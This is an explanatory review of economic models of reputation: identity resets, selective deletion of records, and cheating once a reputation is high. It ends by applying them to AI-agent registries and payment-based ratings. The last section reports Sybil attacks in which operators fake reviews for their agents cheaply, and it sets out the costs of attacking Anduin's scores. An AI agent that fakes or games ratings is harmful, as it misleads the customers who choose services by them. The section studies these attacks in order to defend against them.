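| Seller | Value of a clean start | Cost of the worst start, N = 30 | Cost of the worst start, N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent sales (δ = 0.999, w = 1.5c) | 239c | 33c (14%) | 1.1c (0.5%) |
| Less frequent sales (δ = 0.99, w = 2c) | 69c | 34c (49%) | 1.1c (1.6%) |

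The number of reports displayed made no difference to the seller's best payoff when identities were permanent. Dellarocas proves that if sellers can replace their identities, no published history can do better than the latest rating alone. Under any system, even the best-placed seller must lose at least c/[δ(β − α)] by receiving a bad report instead of a good one. Starting over as a newcomer cannot be worth more than what remains after that loss, or the seller would re-enter under a new identity.

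### Erasing one entry at a time

A seller who changes names loses the good reports along with the bad ones, but one who bribes or threatens a customer into deleting a complaint keeps the good ones. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023) studies a firm that can erase records selectively. Honest firms always deliver high quality and never erase anything. Opportunistic firms can erase the record of each sale for less than high quality would have cost them. Customers see the entries that remain but not how many are missing or how old the firm is.

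If a firm can erase any sale from its record and customers are sure it is an opportunist, it never delivers high quality. Once it has the record that brings the best treatment, it has nothing more to gain from honest work, so it shirks and erases the sale to keep that record. Customers foresee this and don't trust the record, so the firm has no reason to build it.

If the firm might be honest, customers trust longer records more, because honest firms add an entry with every sale. Opportunists therefore do some honest work to lengthen their records. But Pei proves that if firms last long enough, an opportunist's average payoff per period cannot exceed (1 − δ)k/δ, where k is the cost of erasing a sale. Suppose a trusted firm earns 1 per period when it delivers high quality, high quality costs 1, erasing costs 0.5 and δ is 0.99. The opportunist then averages at most about 0.005 per period, whereas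 a very patient firm that couldn't erase anything would average close to 1.

An honest sale earns the opportunist 0.5 less than shirking and erasing the evidence, so it must raise the value of the opportunist's future profits by enough to compensate. Since that value has a ceiling, the opportunist in the example will make at most about 400 honest sales. If firms last 100,000 periods on average, only 0.4% of honest firms have records of 400 entries or fewer at any moment. If opportunists never left a bad sale on display, all their records would be this short, and they would outnumber honest firms with such records even if 99% of all firms were honest.

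Customers would therefore distrust short records. Trust can recover only if enough opportunists stop pretending to be honest and leave a bad sale on their records. They will do that only if a clean record is worth no more to them than the cost of erasing the sale. Pei's limit comes from that cost. Honest firms also suffer, because customers cannot tell them from opportunists until the honest firms have long records.

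In earlier models, a platform could preserve a reputation by showing buyers only part of the record. In Pei's model, having honest firms disclose less raises payoffs only when honest firms are common.

*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) extends the idea to a large community in which people meet at random and each decides whether to leave the result of a meeting on their own record. If people stay in the community long enough, they almost never cooperate, however patient they are. They can always keep their current record by leaving a result off it, so they cooperate only if doing so improves their prospects. Their prospects can improve only a limited number of times, and after that they defect for the rest of a long stay.

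People who stay only briefly have too little to gain later from cooperating now. When people stay for an intermediate length of time, the outcome depends on g, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and ℓ, the loss a person avoids by defecting against a defector. If g is no larger than ℓ, a person benefits no more from defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, and economists call the two people's actions complements.

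This prevents cooperation because nobody works to get the best record. People who have it always defect, since they have no better record to earn. It is worth having only if others cooperate with them more than with people whose records are worse. But when actions are complements, anyone willing to cooperate with a certain defector is at least as willing to cooperate with anyone else, so the best record brings no better treatment. The proof applies to equilibria that survive small private differences in payoffs, the same test that Bhaskar and Thomas used.

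If g is larger than ℓ, actions are substitutes, and some cooperation is possible. In the equilibrium Pei constructs, "seniors" have cooperated at least once and now defect against everyone. "Juniors," who have not yet cooperated, always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other to become seniors. With g = 1, ℓ = 0.2, an average stay of two periods and no other discounting, about 60% of people are juniors, and 40% of all choices are cooperative. If people stayed much longer, there would be too few juniors to make seniority worth having.

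This reverses the earlier results on records that show only a person's own actions, where cooperation was easier when g was smaller than ℓ. Selective deletion can also do much more damage than a change of name. In Friedman and Resnick's game, g and ℓ are both 1, so actions count as complements. Free new names reduce that community's gains from cooperation by 5% in the example above, but if its members could delete single entries, Pei's result would rule out any cooperation that passes the test.

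### Cashing in a reputation

In these models, the gain from cheating doesn't grow with the cheat's reputation, but in many markets it does, because people trust a well-regarded seller with more money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models someone whose volume of business, v, grows with their rating and the amount of evidence behind it. An honest person earns a fee f on each unit of business. A cheat takes a share θ of the business in hand, pays a cost R to restart, and begins again with very little business.

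If each transaction barely changes the rating and V₀ is the value of starting again, honesty pays when

**fv/(1 − δ) ≥ θv − R + δV₀.**

A better reputation brings more business, and each extra unit of business adds f/(1 − δ) to the value of staying honest and θ to the amount a cheat can take. If θ is larger, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting.

A deposit that cheats forfeit can change whether cheating is more profitable than honesty. If the deposit equals a share *s* of the business, a cheat keeps only *θ − s* per unit. Honest people also lose the return their deposit could have earned elsewhere. If that return is *a* per period, their net fee falls to *f − as*.

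The table applies the condition with Gatta and colleagues' values of θ = 0.7, f = 0.06 and a = 0.03. Business ranges from 0 to 1, and a newcomer has 0.01.

| δ | Restart cost | Deposit | Who cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | None | Those with business above 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 10% of business | Nobody |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | None | Nobody |
| 0.95 | 0 | None | Those with business below 0.27 |

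In the first row, the most trusted people are the ones who cheat. In the last row, restarting is free and people with little business cheat repeatedly, while those with more business don't because they have too much to lose.

Raising the deposit can make cheating more tempting for people with a lot of business if a is greater than 1 − δ, although in this version of the model it never turns an honest person into a cheat as long as a is below the fee f. Deposits also reduce the quality that honest people deliver, because extra business earns them less. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, and suggest paying a return on it. But somebody has to decide when a person has misbehaved and should lose the deposit. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees because they don't require that decision.

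The model also implies that platform users often have more reason to cheat if they can continue under their old name with a damaged rating than if they must start from nothing. This is because part of their reputation survives under the old name.

### Ratings for AI agents

Gatta and colleagues apply their model to AI agents, programs that sell services and pay each other without a person approving every step. Operators can create new identities for these agents very cheaply. Since January 2026, a standard called ERC-8004 has provided public blockchain registries where agents can register and customers can rate them.

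In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined these registries on three blockchains up to mid-May. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file listing at least one working service. The registry blocks owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still rate them from another address. Computer scientists call the use of many fake identities a Sybil attack.

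| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

If an operator can repair its agent's rating for $0.0027, the condition in the previous section implies that the rating cannot motivate any effort that costs more than that.

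Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, proposed replacing reviews with payment records. They collected data on 66 million payments made through x402, a system that lets programs pay for online services. The payments totaled $6.1 million over 157 days, and the median was one cent.

Suppose a buyer already pays provider A and is considering provider B. Anduin scores B based on other customers who have paid both, and the score is higher the more they have paid to each. An attacker who owns B can create fake customers and have them pay B, losing little more than the transaction fees because the money comes straight back. But these customers raise B's score only to the extent that they also pay A, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that B's fake score can never exceed what the attacker has paid to honest providers, however many identities the attacker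 creates.

They tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later tried a new provider. To reach the top of all these buyers' lists, an attacker would need to spend $8,259, or 20% of what the buyers had spent in total. Under a standard method that counts shared customers but ignores how much they paid, the same attack would cost $358. The two methods were about equally accurate, and each ranked the buyer's next choice of provider first for about 23% of buyers. Smaller attacks are much cheaper, even with Anduin. Reaching the top 25 on every list would cost $554, and topping the list of the biggest buyer, who had spent $12,612, would cost $291.

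This accuracy test shows whether the ratings predict what buyers will choose, which may differ from what serves them best. The guarantee assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses, so it doesn't cover a provider that earns trust honestly and then exploits it.

A provider that cheats and returns under a new address has no score until customers of other providers start paying it, and the same is true of an honest newcomer. Buyers who have not yet paid anyone see no ratings, so Ramji and colleagues suggest that they start with a list of vetted providers.
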